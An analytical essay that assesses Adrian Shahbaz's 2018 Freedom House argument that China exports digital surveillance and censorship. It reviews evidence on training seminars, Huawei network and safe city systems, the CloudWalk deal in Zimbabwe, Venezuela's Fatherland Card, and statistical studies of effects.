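# Adrian Shahbaz on China's export of digital surveillance and control

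## What Shahbaz claims, and how his claim has changed

Adrian Shahbaz is a researcher at Freedom House, an American nonprofit that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. In October 2018 he wrote the main essay in *Freedom on the Net 2018*, Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom. He argued that the Chinese government was spreading its way of controlling the internet to other governments, by training their officials and through the networks and surveillance systems that Chinese companies supplied. He called the wider trend "digital authoritarianism", meaning the use of digital technology by governments to censor, watch and control their populations.

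At the time he was Freedom House's research director for technology and democracy. He had earlier worked for the United Nations, the European Parliament and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, according to Freedom House (2022), which made him vice president for research and analysis in April 2022. Freedom House's *Our Experts* still lists him with that title, alongside Jamie Fly, who became chief executive in February 2026. His responsibilities go well beyond the internet to include the flagship survey *Freedom in the World* and newer work on China's global influence, according to the National Press Foundation.

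Much of what is attributed to Shahbaz is institutional or co-written, and some of it came from other people. Michael Abramowitz, then Freedom House's president, and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, wrote the 2018 *Washington Post* op-ed on the same theme. Allie Funk, Shahbaz's colleague and frequent co-author, made the much-quoted remark in *TIME* in 2023 about China exporting its model.

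### How Freedom House makes the report, and who pays for it

For the 2018 edition, more than 70 analysts answered 21 questions about access, freedom of expression and privacy in each of 65 countries, which together had 87 percent of the world's internet users. Each country's answers add up to a score on a 100-point scale and a label of Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Analysts for 23 of the countries, including China, Vietnam, Uganda and Zimbabwe, asked to remain anonymous, according to Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018). Their anonymity is prudent, but it makes it harder for outsiders to weigh the judgements behind those scores.

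The scores measure conditions inside a country, regardless of who built its networks. The material on Chinese exports came from a separate tally of trainings, network equipment and surveillance systems, which covered January 2017 to the report's publication. The same edition can therefore record a falling score and a Chinese contract for one country even if neither explains the other.

The US State Department helped pay for the 2018 report, along with the Dutch foreign ministry, Google, the Internet Society, the New York Community Trust and Oath, a media company that Verizon owned. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2023) still lists the State Department as a funder, as well as Amazon, Google and Verizon. The department ended its grant on March 4, 2025, as part of a wider freeze on foreign aid, according to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025). Freedom House says its donors have no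 influence over its findings.

The US government's funding of the report is a reason to check its China material independently, but not to discard it. The government was restricting Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese equipment makers, in the same months that it was paying for a report that criticised Chinese equipment. But the report also marked the United States down and faulted Congress for renewing broad surveillance powers, which one would not expect from a government mouthpiece.

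### The China model at home

The "China model", as Shahbaz called it, combines extensive censorship with automated surveillance, and uses laws to make companies carry out both. Its best-known part is the Great Firewall, the filtering system that keeps people in China from reaching Facebook, YouTube and many foreign news sites. The legal part took shape with the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017. The law put internet policy under one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and required companies to register users under their real names, stop banned content immediately, and keep data about Chinese users inside the country.

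Hundreds of further directives followed, nearly one every two days by Freedom House's count. The authorities also targeted virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around the firewall, and Apple deleted hundreds of them from its Chinese app store. The system has kept growing since. Vesteinsson and Baker (2025), in *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, cite research showing that provincial authorities sometimes block ten times as much as the national firewall does.

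Surveillance went furthest in Xinjiang, the western region that is home to the Uyghur Muslim minority. The authorities there used facial recognition and other tools to monitor residents. Leaked documents and other evidence that surfaced in August 2018 suggested they were holding as many as a million Muslims in internment camps, many of them for nonviolent activity online.

Shahbaz's 2018 account of social credit is now out of date. He described a nationwide system, due for full rollout in 2020, that would rate each citizen's trustworthiness using data on their online and offline behaviour, and he saw Xinjiang as a preview of its effects. China never introduced such a national score. It runs a patchwork of blacklists and registries, which largely concern businesses and people who defy court judgments, plus some local scoring trials.

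Other parts of his account have held up better. The blacklists that kept millions of people off planes and trains were real. He also distinguished the state's plans from Sesame Credit, a voluntary score that Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial offered its customers, when much of the press conflated the two. But China never had a single rating system for a whole population that it could export.

### The argument of 2018

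Laid out as premises, the essay's argument has four steps:

1. Beijing has a model of internet control and wants other governments to adopt it.
2. It spreads the model by training foreign officials and journalists, by supplying equipment through Chinese companies, and by pressing foreign companies to follow Chinese rules outside China.
3. Governments on the receiving end become more repressive.
4. Democracies should therefore act to slow the spread and offer something better.

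Shahbaz based the first premise on Xi Jinping's address to the Communist Party congress in October 2017, in which Xi spoke of making China a "cyber superpower" and offered its path as "a new option for other countries and nations". The passage that Freedom House quotes is about countries speeding up their development while keeping their independence. Shahbaz interpreted the offer as including China's management of the internet. His reading is fair, and he cited party policy journals to support it, but the quotation alone does not establish it.

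Most of the essay's detail comes under the second premise, including seminars for people from 36 of the 65 countries. The cases of pressure on companies fit oddly there. After the hotel group Marriott listed Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Macau as "countries" in a customer survey, the Cyberspace Administration blocked its website and booking app until it declared support for China's territorial integrity. Delta, United and American Airlines gave in to demands to list Taiwan as part of China. Mercedes-Benz apologised for quoting the Dalai Lama in an Instagram advertisement. In each case Beijing was policing what foreigners say about China, and no other government gained a tool or a law. The cases are therefore better evidence of an assertive China than of an exported model.

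The third premise has the least support, because Shahbaz's only evidence for it was the order of events. Vietnamese officials attended a training in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that closely resembles China's. Uganda and Tanzania passed restrictive laws after Chinese companies and officials had become more active in Africa. Shahbaz wrote that one thing "followed" or "preceded" the other, and he conceded that what happens in the seminars is not always clear.

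The fourth premise could hold, at least in part, even if the third is false. Shahbaz also argued that Chinese-built networks might give Chinese intelligence agencies access to the world's data, which would be a reason for democracies to act even if no buyer became more repressive.

### Transfer, emulation and rule-making

The word "spread" covers several processes that require different evidence. One is transfer, in which Chinese organizations give a foreign government equipment, software, training or legal know-how. Contracts, shipments and attendance lists can prove a transfer.

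A government can copy China's methods without any Chinese participation. Russia is a good example. In *Protecting a Free and Open Internet*, his written testimony to a US House trade subcommittee, Shahbaz (2024) said the Russian government "has long admired" the Great Firewall and has passed laws and developed infrastructure for its own "sovereign internet". Admiration is harder to document than a sale, and two countries' laws may be similar for other reasons.

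Chinese diplomats and their allies also try, at the United Nations and elsewhere, to change which state controls over the internet count as legitimate. This rule-making can succeed even if China exports no surveillance equipment.

The 2018 essay moves between all of these without signaling the shifts. It also includes evidence that the practices governments copy do not always originate in China. Freedom House credits Russia with pioneering the regulation of popular social media users as if they were news outlets, through a 2014 law. China did not begin enforcing its own permit rules for accounts that post news until June 2017, and Egypt passed a similar law in 2018.

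### What he has stressed since 2018

A year later the emphasis had moved to the United States. In *The Crisis of Social Media*, Shahbaz and Funk (2019) wrote that China and Russia had done enormous damage, but that the leading platforms were American and their exploitation by antidemocratic forces was "in large part a product of American neglect". Political leaders in 38 of the 65 countries were employing people to covertly shape opinion online. Mass surveillance, once available only to the leading intelligence agencies, had become affordable for many more states. This account rests on cheap tools and weak regulation, and does not depend on anyone in Beijing wanting to spread anything.

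Shahbaz again presented China as an example for others in an interview for the George W. Bush Institute, *The Internet Expands Freedom of Expression — If We Keep the Net Free*, saying it "offers a model to many authoritarians and would-be authoritarians". The interview is undated, but he refers in it to his team's 2021 report and still has the title he gave up in April 2022. His main example was the internet shutdown in Xinjiang during the 2009 riots, the first he knew of to cut off millions of people. He said Egypt then "mimicked" it during the Arab Spring, as did Iran during its own protests.

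That is a loose claim of emulation. A government that controls its telecom companies can order them to cut service without any Chinese equipment or advice, and Shahbaz gave no evidence that the Egyptian government was following China's example in Xinjiang. He said that governments "purchase tools" for surveillance but did not name a seller. He was more specific about the United Nations, where he said China, Russia and Iran were trying to rewrite the rules and a proposed cybercrime treaty threatened to criminalise speech that democracies protect.

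Funk, Shahbaz and Kian Vesteinsson wrote the main essay for 2023, "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence". Freedom House explains that its staff collected cases for the essay from across 70 countries in which AI made digital repression worse. "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence" took a global view and focused on the technology rather than on any single exporter.

Shahbaz's September 2024 testimony is his fullest recent statement on how controls spread. It centres on data localization, the legal duty to store data about a country's residents on servers inside that country. He said that governments pass such laws in the name of national security, economic growth or privacy, and that once the data is on local servers, the security agencies can demand it. A company then has to hand over information on journalists, dissidents or minorities or risk losing the market. China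 was one of his clearest examples. Russia has similar laws, and companies that refuse to comply there eventually have to leave.

He worried that this would become normal. Beijing and Moscow were working with other authoritarian governments to reshape global norms, and the United States had helped them a year earlier, when its trade representative dropped support for cross-border data flows at the World Trade Organization. If the norms kept changing, companies in "backsliding democracies" would face the same demands.

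The testimony doesn't mention Chinese cameras, network contracts or training seminars. The hearing was on digital trade rules, but that only partly explains the omission. Shahbaz has not withdrawn what he wrote in 2018. When he spoke of authoritarian regimes pushing "their models" abroad, he was referring to Russia as well as China, and to their efforts in international institutions. In 2025 he wrote a Freedom House commentary about his own country's use of AI surveillance in immigration enforcement, which he placed within a global trend of states watching noncitizens more closely.

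The firmest recent claims about Chinese exports come from Shahbaz's colleagues. Vesteinsson and Baker write that leaked documents confirmed that a Chinese company had exported the technology behind the Great Firewall to help other governments censor, including Myanmar's military regime. They add that Pakistan had deployed Chinese website-blocking technology against supporters of former prime minister Imran Khan. Freedom House's *As Authoritarians Invest in Online Censorship, Democracies Must Meet the Challenge* (2025), a commentary published alongside that edition, links the firm that supplied Pakistan to clients in Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. These are transfers in the strict sense, and more direct evidence than the sequence of trainings and laws that Shahbaz had in 2018. Freedom House's credits list his contribution to the 2025 edition as feedback on the summary of findings.

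The same commentary also describes governments emulating Iran and Russia as well as China. Cambodia's plan to route all internet traffic through government-controlled gateways copies moves in "China, Iran, and Russia", and Belarus has approved a "Russian-style" plan for digital sovereignty.

By October 2026, the main essay no longer discussed Chinese exports. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, wrote mostly about Iran and Russia cutting their populations off from the global network, and about laws that require age checks on social media. The essay describes China as one of the world's worst environments for internet freedom and as a government that uses child protection as a pretext for ending anonymity online. The omission of exports is only weak evidence that they have slowed, since Freedom House had paused coverage of 34 countries and assessed only 38. But the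 essay doesn't mention China even when it describes Kyrgyzstan's decision in July 2025 to give a state-run provider a monopoly on international internet traffic, a chokepoint much like the one Cambodia is planning.

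## What China has supplied: training, networks and surveillance systems

Shahbaz's claim that China has supplied many governments is the easiest part of the argument to check, since sales and seminars leave records. In *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, Shahbaz (2018) reported that Chinese officials had held trainings or seminars with people from 36 of the 65 countries Freedom House assessed. Shahbaz also reported that Chinese companies had installed internet or mobile network equipment in at least 38 countries and were supplying facial recognition or similar monitoring systems in 18 of the 65.

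A table in the same edition breaks these totals down by country. Freedom House listed 57 of the 65 countries as receiving training, networks or surveillance systems from China, but only seven as receiving all three: Kenya, Pakistan, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Venezuela, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

### Training

A country counts towards the 36 if China hosted any of its officials or leading media figures for a seminar on new media or information management, so a group of editors counts as much as a delegation from an interior ministry. One three-week seminar for senior Arab media staff drew people from Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and could account for seven of the 36 on its own.

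The seminar that came closest to teaching censorship was a two-week course on "cyberspace management" that China held in November 2017 for officials from countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. The officials toured the headquarters of a company involved in "big data public-opinion management ...". Its products included tools for tracking negative opinion in real time and a "positive energy public-opinion guidance system". The visit was presumably meant both to teach the officials and to sell them the products.

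The media visits look more like ordinary public diplomacy. Philippine media officials and journalists spent two weeks in China in May 2018 learning about "new media development" and "socialist journalism with Chinese characteristics". Senior Thai media staff heard about "the Chinese Dream" and the role of new media in domestic and international affairs. Shahbaz conceded that the content of such seminars is often unclear, so we can't tell from attendance alone whether anyone learned a usable technique.

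The count of 36 countries also leaves out training that is probably more practical than lectures on Chinese journalism for editors, such as teaching police officers to operate surveillance systems. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (Weber 2024), a study for the International Republican Institute, an American democracy-promotion group, covers training by Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the digital forensics firm Meiya Pico. It also covers Chinese police training in Ecuador, Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia, none of which appear in Freedom House's training column.

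### Network equipment

The figure of 38 countries is the largest of the three but the weakest evidence that China's model is spreading, because phone companies everywhere need base stations and cables, and Chinese firms sell them. Freedom House rated nine of the 38 countries Free, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Huawei was building a public Wi-Fi network in Mexico and a 5G network in Bangladesh, while China's state-owned carriers were laying fibre-optic links to Myanmar, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal.

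Network equipment matters for censorship because all of a country's traffic has to pass through it. Data travels in small packets, each with an address on the outside and content inside. An ordinary router reads the address and sends the packet on. A "middlebox" with deep packet inspection also examines the content. It identifies the website or app the packet belongs to, checks that against the operator's rules, and forwards, slows, records or discards the packet. Encryption hides the content of a message but often leaves the name of the website visible, so the operator can still block the site.

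Network operators also use middleboxes to manage congestion and stop malicious traffic, so finding one does not prove censorship. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), by the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, cites research that found Huawei middleboxes in 72 countries and evidence of their use for censorship in at least 18. Top10VPN's *China's Surveillance State* (2021) lists Cuba, Burundi and Turkey among the countries where the devices blocked websites. In the remaining countries, as many as 54, the government may have had the means to censor with Huawei equipment, but researchers had not documented it doing so.

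Shahbaz cites the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa as an example of how Chinese-built networks might expose data to Beijing. China built the headquarters, including its computer network, for $200 million. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing unnamed insiders, reported that the building's computers had sent confidential data to Shanghai every day for five years. China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd, and Moussa Faki Mahamat, the chair of the African Union Commission, said the allegations were false. Shahbaz mentions the allegation but not the denials. Officials who depended on Chinese funding had a motive to deny it, but without public forensic evidence it remains unproven. Even if true, it would be evidence of Chinese spying and would not show that any African government had become better at controlling its own citizens.

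### How a safe city system works

The 18 countries are the most relevant to the fear of an exported police state. Many of the systems that people have in mind are "safe city" projects, to use Huawei's term. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China’s Global Surveillance Exports*, describes their core as a platform that combines data from many sources and feeds one or more command centres. Travers, in *Algorithmic Coloniality* (2024), a study of Zimbabwe, explains the face-matching part. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

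1. Cameras film people and vehicles in public places, and a network carries the footage to a data centre.
2. Software finds each face in the picture, locates features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and converts their positions into a mathematical description, or template. Other software reads number plates.
3. The system compares the template with those in a database, such as a national identity register or a police watchlist.
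4. If it finds a close enough match, it can alert the command centre, where staff can also consult criminal records and other government databases before they send anyone out.

A city that buys only cameras gets much less than a full surveillance system. Different companies often supply different layers of a system. Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep* reports that Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, has 335 Huawei cameras and software that alerts the authorities when it identifies someone on a wanted list, but that Huawei says it did not provide the recognition software. Greitens mentions reports of cities that combine Chinese and Western technology in one system.

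Shahbaz introduced the list of 18 countries by writing that Chinese firms had equipped "governments that lack respect for human rights". That describes some of them poorly. Freedom House rated the internet Not Free in only five (Kazakhstan, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Venezuela). Eleven were Partly Free, and Germany and Armenia were Free.

### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

The only surveillance deal Shahbaz described in any detail was Zimbabwe's with CloudWalk, a facial recognition start-up from Guangzhou. CloudWalk signed a framework agreement with the Zimbabwean government in March 2018. It covered finance, public security and airports, according to Marbridge Daily's *CloudWalk to Provide AI Tech and Equipment for Zimbabwe's Finance, Security Industries* (2018), a summary of the company's announcement. CloudWalk presented the agreement as the Chinese AI industry's first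 project in Africa and a test for further exports. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* reported that the company would also help set up a national face database and provide security systems for railway and bus stations.

Zimbabweans learned the terms of the CloudWalk deal largely from Chinese media. *Digest* (2018), from the local press-freedom group MISA Zimbabwe, called the details of the country's new agreements with China "sketchy" and relied on the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, for its information on this one. Yao Zhiqiang, a CloudWalk director, told the same newspaper that the company was "lucky" to get the order, which came on the recommendation of Guangzhou's government. Identity Week's *Chinese facial ID firm targets Africa* carries the interview, in which Yao also said the Zimbabweans had been looking for a broad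 package of infrastructure and technology, not only facial recognition.

The deal was unusual because it included biometric data. Shahbaz wrote that Zimbabwe would send China this data on millions of its people so that CloudWalk could train its software to recognise darker skin. Face-matching software learns from large collections of labelled faces and tends to make more mistakes with people who resemble few of them. Zimbabweans had no say in the transfer. CloudWalk would have a better product to sell to other governments, and Shahbaz thought China's own police would also benefit.

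It is much less clear whether CloudWalk ever received the data. In May 2018 the company was still waiting for the government's database and was training its software on faces it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Further progress depended on cameras and networks that Zimbabwe did not yet have, and an approaching election added to the uncertainty. In June 2022 the same outlet published *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, but despite the headline, the text said only that the company was "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters. Seven months later, Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) stated that CloudWalk was already harvesting the data of millions of voters for storage and processing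 in China. Both accounts could be right if the handover took place between the two reports, but they are weak evidence that it did.

There is more evidence that equipment arrived. Travers, who draws mainly on Zimbabwean journalism and official statements, reports that a presidential adviser confirmed the delivery of CloudWalk's facial recognition cameras. Hikvision donated similar technology. Zimbabwe's government has reportedly used the donated cameras at airports and border posts, and in the eastern city of Mutare. In February 2021 it opened a national data centre, built with the Chinese government, and planned to link it to other state databases. BusinessLIVE (2023) reports that police have also put up traffic cameras in Harare and Bulawayo with Huawei's help. Press reports put Huawei's wider contract for a national camera grid at $100 million over five years, but Huawei disputes this.

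Zimbabwe has continued to install surveillance equipment. Workers have been fitting cameras capable of facial recognition into street lights and parking zones in Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls, according to CITE's *Zim's AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns*. The country has clearly been acquiring the parts of a national surveillance system from several Chinese suppliers, but the evidence that it has the working national face database CloudWalk promised in 2018 is weak.

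### ZTE and Venezuela's Fatherland Card

Venezuela's "Fatherland Card," an electronic identity document that the government uses to distribute social aid, is a stronger case. Shahbaz briefly mentioned suspicions that officials could use its data to monitor and pressure voters, but he did not mention that ZTE had helped create the card. Reuters did not publish its investigation of ZTE's role until November 2018, just after his essay appeared.

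ZTE provided the servers for the card's database and developed its mobile payment application, according to Carter and Carter, who rely on the Reuters investigation. The database records people's voting behaviour, party membership, social media use, finances and medical histories. President Nicolás Maduro's government appears to use it to steer benefits to loyalists and monitor dissidents. A Venezuelan technical adviser said of an earlier visit to China, "What we saw in China changed everything." The adviser was accused of treason after objecting to the project.

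Venezuela illustrates Shahbaz's thesis better than Zimbabwe does. Venezuelan officials saw a Chinese system, wanted something like it, and got a Chinese company to build important parts of it. The card gives the state leverage because poor people need the benefits tied to it, and it doesn't depend on facial recognition.

### Why the counts differ

Freedom House's count of 18 countries was the lowest of several published within about eighteen months. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, covered 43 countries in April 2019. That autumn, *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, identified 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries. Steven Feldstein, in a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, found Chinese-supplied AI surveillance in 63 countries, and Greitens's dataset has at least 80. Huawei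 claimed in its 2018 annual report that its safe city systems were in over 700 cities across more than 100 countries, and Carter and Carter cite a figure for ZTE of 160 cities in 45 countries by 2019.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, 2018 | 18 countries | AI surveillance by any Chinese company since January 2017, in a sample of 65 countries |
| ASPI, April 2019 | 43 countries | Surveillance technology from the large Chinese companies it tracks |
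| CSIS, 2019 | 52 countries | Huawei safe city agreements, including memoranda of understanding |
| Feldstein, 2019 | 63 countries | AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies, out of 176 countries |
| Greitens, 2020 | At least 80 countries | Police and public security platforms by any Chinese company since 2008 |
| Huawei, 2018 annual report | Over 700 cities in more than 100 countries | The company's own total for its safe city systems |
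| ZTE, by 2019 | 160 cities in 45 countries | Its safe city systems |

Sample size seems to explain much of the gap. Freedom House counted 18 of the 65 countries it looked at, or 28 percent. The same share of the world's roughly 195 countries would be about 54, close to what CSIS found. This is only a rough check, because Freedom House did not pick its countries at random and CSIS counted Huawei alone.

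Counts also depend on how surveillance is defined. Some researchers include any digital infrastructure and others only smart city projects, according to *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a review of the evidence. ASPI's *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021) describes a project that tracks the overseas expansion of Chinese technology companies, from telecoms to biotechnology. The project's November 2019 update listed 115 smart city or public security projects but 295 "surveillance relationships" in 96 countries, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The 115 projects were more than twice the 43 listed seven months earlier, and new data sets are a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in sales. Greitens used a stricter definition than most, excluding cities that had only bought Hikvision cameras.

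The agreements CSIS counted include both memoranda and contracts, and may not have led to working systems. Each might cover a whole country or a single private development. The Philippines agreed in November 2018 to a Huawei system with 12,000 cameras, but did not expect it to be fully operational until 2022. Uganda, by contrast, has a $126 million Huawei system that can recognise faces and number plates, according to Lighthouse Reports' *False Promise of Biometrics*, though Freedom House's table lists the country only for network equipment.

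Huawei's total deserves the least trust. The company declined to give Greitens a list of the countries, and it has an interest in looking popular. Its marketing has also been unreliable where outsiders can check it. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its systems covered, but CSIS found a smaller drop in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa in police figures. Carter and Carter cite 230 cities for 2018 and 700 for 2019, a jump that is hard to explain by construction alone.

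Greitens nevertheless thinks the policy debate "may actually have underestimated" how far and how fast the technology had spread. She puts the true number of adoptions between the think tanks' counts and Huawei's. She is probably right about the number of countries, since her count is higher than the others despite its stricter definition. But her 80 countries include democracies such as France and Germany, and she counts a country with one platform the same as a country with fifty. Chinese systems have therefore spread more widely than Shahbaz reported in 2018, and their adopters are less distinctively authoritarian than his examples suggest.

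More recent work has not produced a better country total. Carter and Carter's 2025 dataset covers 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries, but it stops in 2017, and they still use the 2019 figures for safe cities. A summary of the report "The Party's AI" in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025) calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. This ranking fits Feldstein's 2019 finding that Huawei supplied at least 50 countries, while NEC of Japan, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14.

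The newest evidence comes from a series of leaks in 2025. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write that the leaks provided insight into how the Chinese surveillance industry works. Their team at Vanderbilt University uncovered internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. Internal documents are a better guide to what a company has done than a tally of press releases, but companies also exaggerate to their clients, and the leaks cover only a few firms.

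## Whether Beijing drives the spread, and whether it increases repression

A record of sales and seminars can't show whether Beijing was pushing a political model or governments abroad simply wanted the products. It also can't show whether those governments became more repressive than they would have been anyway. Later research has cast more doubt on Shahbaz's claim about Beijing's intent than on his claim about the effects.

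### What Beijing wants

Shahbaz wrote that Beijing was cultivating media elites and ministers to create "a network of countries that will follow its lead". His main evidence was Xi Jinping's offer of "a new option" and the training seminars. Chinese officials held the seminars, so companies' desire for profit cannot explain them. Shahbaz was more careful about the companies, and granted that private firms "may have their own reasons" for investing abroad, but he considered all of them beholden to the government.

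The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2020), in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, responds to the wider claim without naming Shahbaz, quoting instead two American politicians, Mark Esper and Adam Schiff. Weiss argues that selling and subsidising surveillance technology is not the same as trying to remake other countries in China's image. She interprets Xi's rhetoric as defensive, an attempt to make room for autocracies in a system that liberal democracies dominate. She also cites research by Maria Repnikova, which found that the seminars aim more to show off China's success than to teach foreign officials its methods.

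Repnikova's finding fits the media seminars better than it fits the 2017 course on "cyberspace management", which included a visit to a seller of opinion-monitoring tools. Weiss's distinction is also narrower than it appears, since a government that wants autocracies to survive has some reason to help them control their citizens. Democracy Digest's *How AI became the autocrats new toolkit* summarises the analyst Paul Scharre's middle position that many governments are happy to copy China's model, though China is not forcing it on the world.

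Iginio Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, goes further than Weiss. He found little proof that China had tried to impose a blueprint on African countries, and says that its officials consistently avoided presenting China as a model when discussing projects there. Like Weiss, he is answering the wider claim, and the Freedom House work he cites is by Shahbaz's colleague Sarah Cook. His account is hard to reconcile with Xi's "new option", although Xi used that phrase in a party congress speech, and officials may speak differently when negotiating over a phone network.

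Gagliardone's evidence on lending is stronger. China lent about $6.8 billion for communications projects in 27 African countries between 2000 and 2016, and almost half of it went to Ethiopia. He argues that the loans mostly followed African governments' own requests. If Beijing had been campaigning to spread a model, it would presumably have distributed the loans more evenly. It was companies, Huawei and ZTE, that advertised Chinese methods, pointing to results in Chinese cities to sell their systems.

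None of this makes the lending harmless. Gagliardone himself notes that China's support strengthened governments over private companies and civil society, whatever Beijing intended.

### Demand and subsidy

The best statistical evidence on which countries buy comes from Carter and Carter, who looked for characteristics that predict the value of a country's Huawei contracts. Populous countries, poorer countries and those that already received Chinese aid had contracts worth more. Autocracies did not have contracts worth more than democracies did once the other characteristics were taken into account, and neither did countries with more coup attempts or natural resources. These results are not what one would expect if Beijing were using Huawei to prop up friendly dictators.

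But demand depends on price, which Beijing influences. Huawei's equipment can be as much as 30 percent cheaper than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies and cheap loans from China's Export-Import Bank. A poor government that chooses Huawei because it is cheaper is responding to Chinese policy, even if nobody in Beijing cares how that government runs its internet. The subsidies don't establish Beijing's motive either, because they could equally be ordinary industrial policy.

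Greitens therefore gives weight both to China's geopolitical interests and its companies' market power and to conditions in the buying countries. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) similarly describes state ambitions and company business as entangled, with local conditions shaping the result. This mixed account seems right for equipment, which leaves the seminars and China's diplomacy as Shahbaz's main evidence of a deliberate push by Beijing.

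### The cancelled conference in Zambia

A recent case involves blunter diplomacy. Zambia had initially supported hosting RightsCon, a large international conference on human rights and technology, in 2026. Sinha (2026) reports in *RightsCon’s Cancellation Signals a Growing Threat to Human Rights and Digital Freedoms* that the government intervened days before the conference was due to open. The organisers had expected more than 5,000 people in Zambia and online, and say the government "effectively cancelled" the event (RightsCon, 2026).

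In *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon*, a policy brief from November, Hangwei Li (2026) points to both Chinese diplomatic pressure and pressures within Zambia. Friedman and Thwing (2026), in *RightsCon Cancellation and International Democracy Promotion*, focus on Zambia's "once-lauded" president and the risk of lionising such leaders. The two explanations are compatible, because a president who already had reasons to dislike the conference would have found it easier to give in to a foreign request.

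If Chinese diplomats did press for the cancellation, that is good evidence that Beijing will act abroad to restrict discussion of digital rights. The case goes further than the Marriott one because a foreign government limited what could happen on its own soil, but it is not a transfer, since Zambia acquired no law or surveillance tool. CIPESA's *Civic Space in Africa Is Not Only Constrained By Arrests, Vague Laws* (2026) links such pressure to transfers, and lists opaque infrastructure deals among the ways African countries are bargaining away their digital future. The link is plausible for a country that depends on Chinese finance, but establishing it would require evidence about the conversations in Lusaka.

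### The laws in Vietnam, Tanzania and Uganda

Shahbaz's argument about laws relies on timing. For example, Vietnamese officials received Chinese training in April 2017, and Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law in June 2018. But Vietnam was already tightening its control of the internet. A 2013 decree had required websites and social networks to keep at least one server in the country, and in June 2017 a court sentenced the blogger known as "Mother Mushroom" to ten years in prison. Such a government has reason both to accept Chinese training and to pass a harsh law, so the two would occur close together even if the officials learned nothing from the training.

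Such coincidences were also bound to be common in 2018. Shahbaz counted 36 of 65 countries that had attended trainings and 18 that had new laws or directives increasing surveillance. Even if the trainings had no influence, we would expect about ten of those 18 countries to have attended one. To show an effect, he would have needed to compare countries that attended with similar countries that did not.

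The dates of Tanzania's laws fit Shahbaz's argument poorly. Weiss writes that Tanzania passed cybersecurity laws in 2015 that mirrored China's. This was before the legislation Shahbaz mentions, and two years before China's Cybersecurity Law took effect. Tanzanian lawmakers may have borrowed from older Chinese rules, but they could not have copied a law China had not yet passed. A Tanzanian official did later speak enviously of China's "safe, constructive, and popular" home-grown social media.

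The evidence is stronger in Uganda. According to Freedom House's 2018 country report, the government announced a centre for monitoring social media in June 2017 and reportedly asked China for technical help with "preventing social media abuse". The telecoms regulator introduced licensing rules for online publishers the following March. The request is a direct link to China, which Shahbaz's essay lacks. But Uganda made the request, and it was for help with monitoring, not with drafting the rules. Uganda had also already passed a law on intercepting communications in 2010 and one restricting online speech in 2011.

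Comparing Vietnam's law with China's, Russia's and Vietnam's own earlier decrees could help show whether it drew on the Chinese text. A researcher would look for unusual definitions that it shares only with China's law. A clause that first appeared in drafts written after the training would be stronger evidence than one that was already there. Drafting records could show how the wording got in, for instance if a seminar participant later sat on the drafting committee or the ministry had commissioned a translation of the Chinese law. Even this would prove only that Vietnam copied Chinese wording, not that Beijing had asked it to.

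### Testing the effect of Huawei's contracts

Carter and Carter cite Shahbaz's essay as one of many works that warn about China's digital exports, and say that "virtually no quantitative evidence" informs the debate. They test these warnings using their dataset of Huawei projects in 64 countries since 2000.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe what a country would have done without its Huawei contract. Carter and Carter estimate this with a technique called generalized synthetic control. The basic idea is easiest to see in an example with invented numbers:

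- Country A scores 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for internet censorship in the three years before it signs a contract.
- Countries B and C never sign one. B scores 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in those years, and C scores 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The average of B and C therefore matches A exactly.
- Some years later B is at 1.1 and C at 1.5, which puts their average at 1.3. This is the estimate of where A would have been without the contract.
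- A has actually reached 1.7, so the estimated effect is 0.4.

The generalized version replaces the simple average with a statistical model. The model identifies trends among the countries without contracts, such as a worldwide rise in censorship, and uses the years before each contract to estimate how closely the buyer followed them. It then projects the buyer's score forward, and Carter and Carter compare the projection with the actual score. This method lets them combine countries that signed in different years. They also adjust for protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity, and analyse autocracies and democracies separately.

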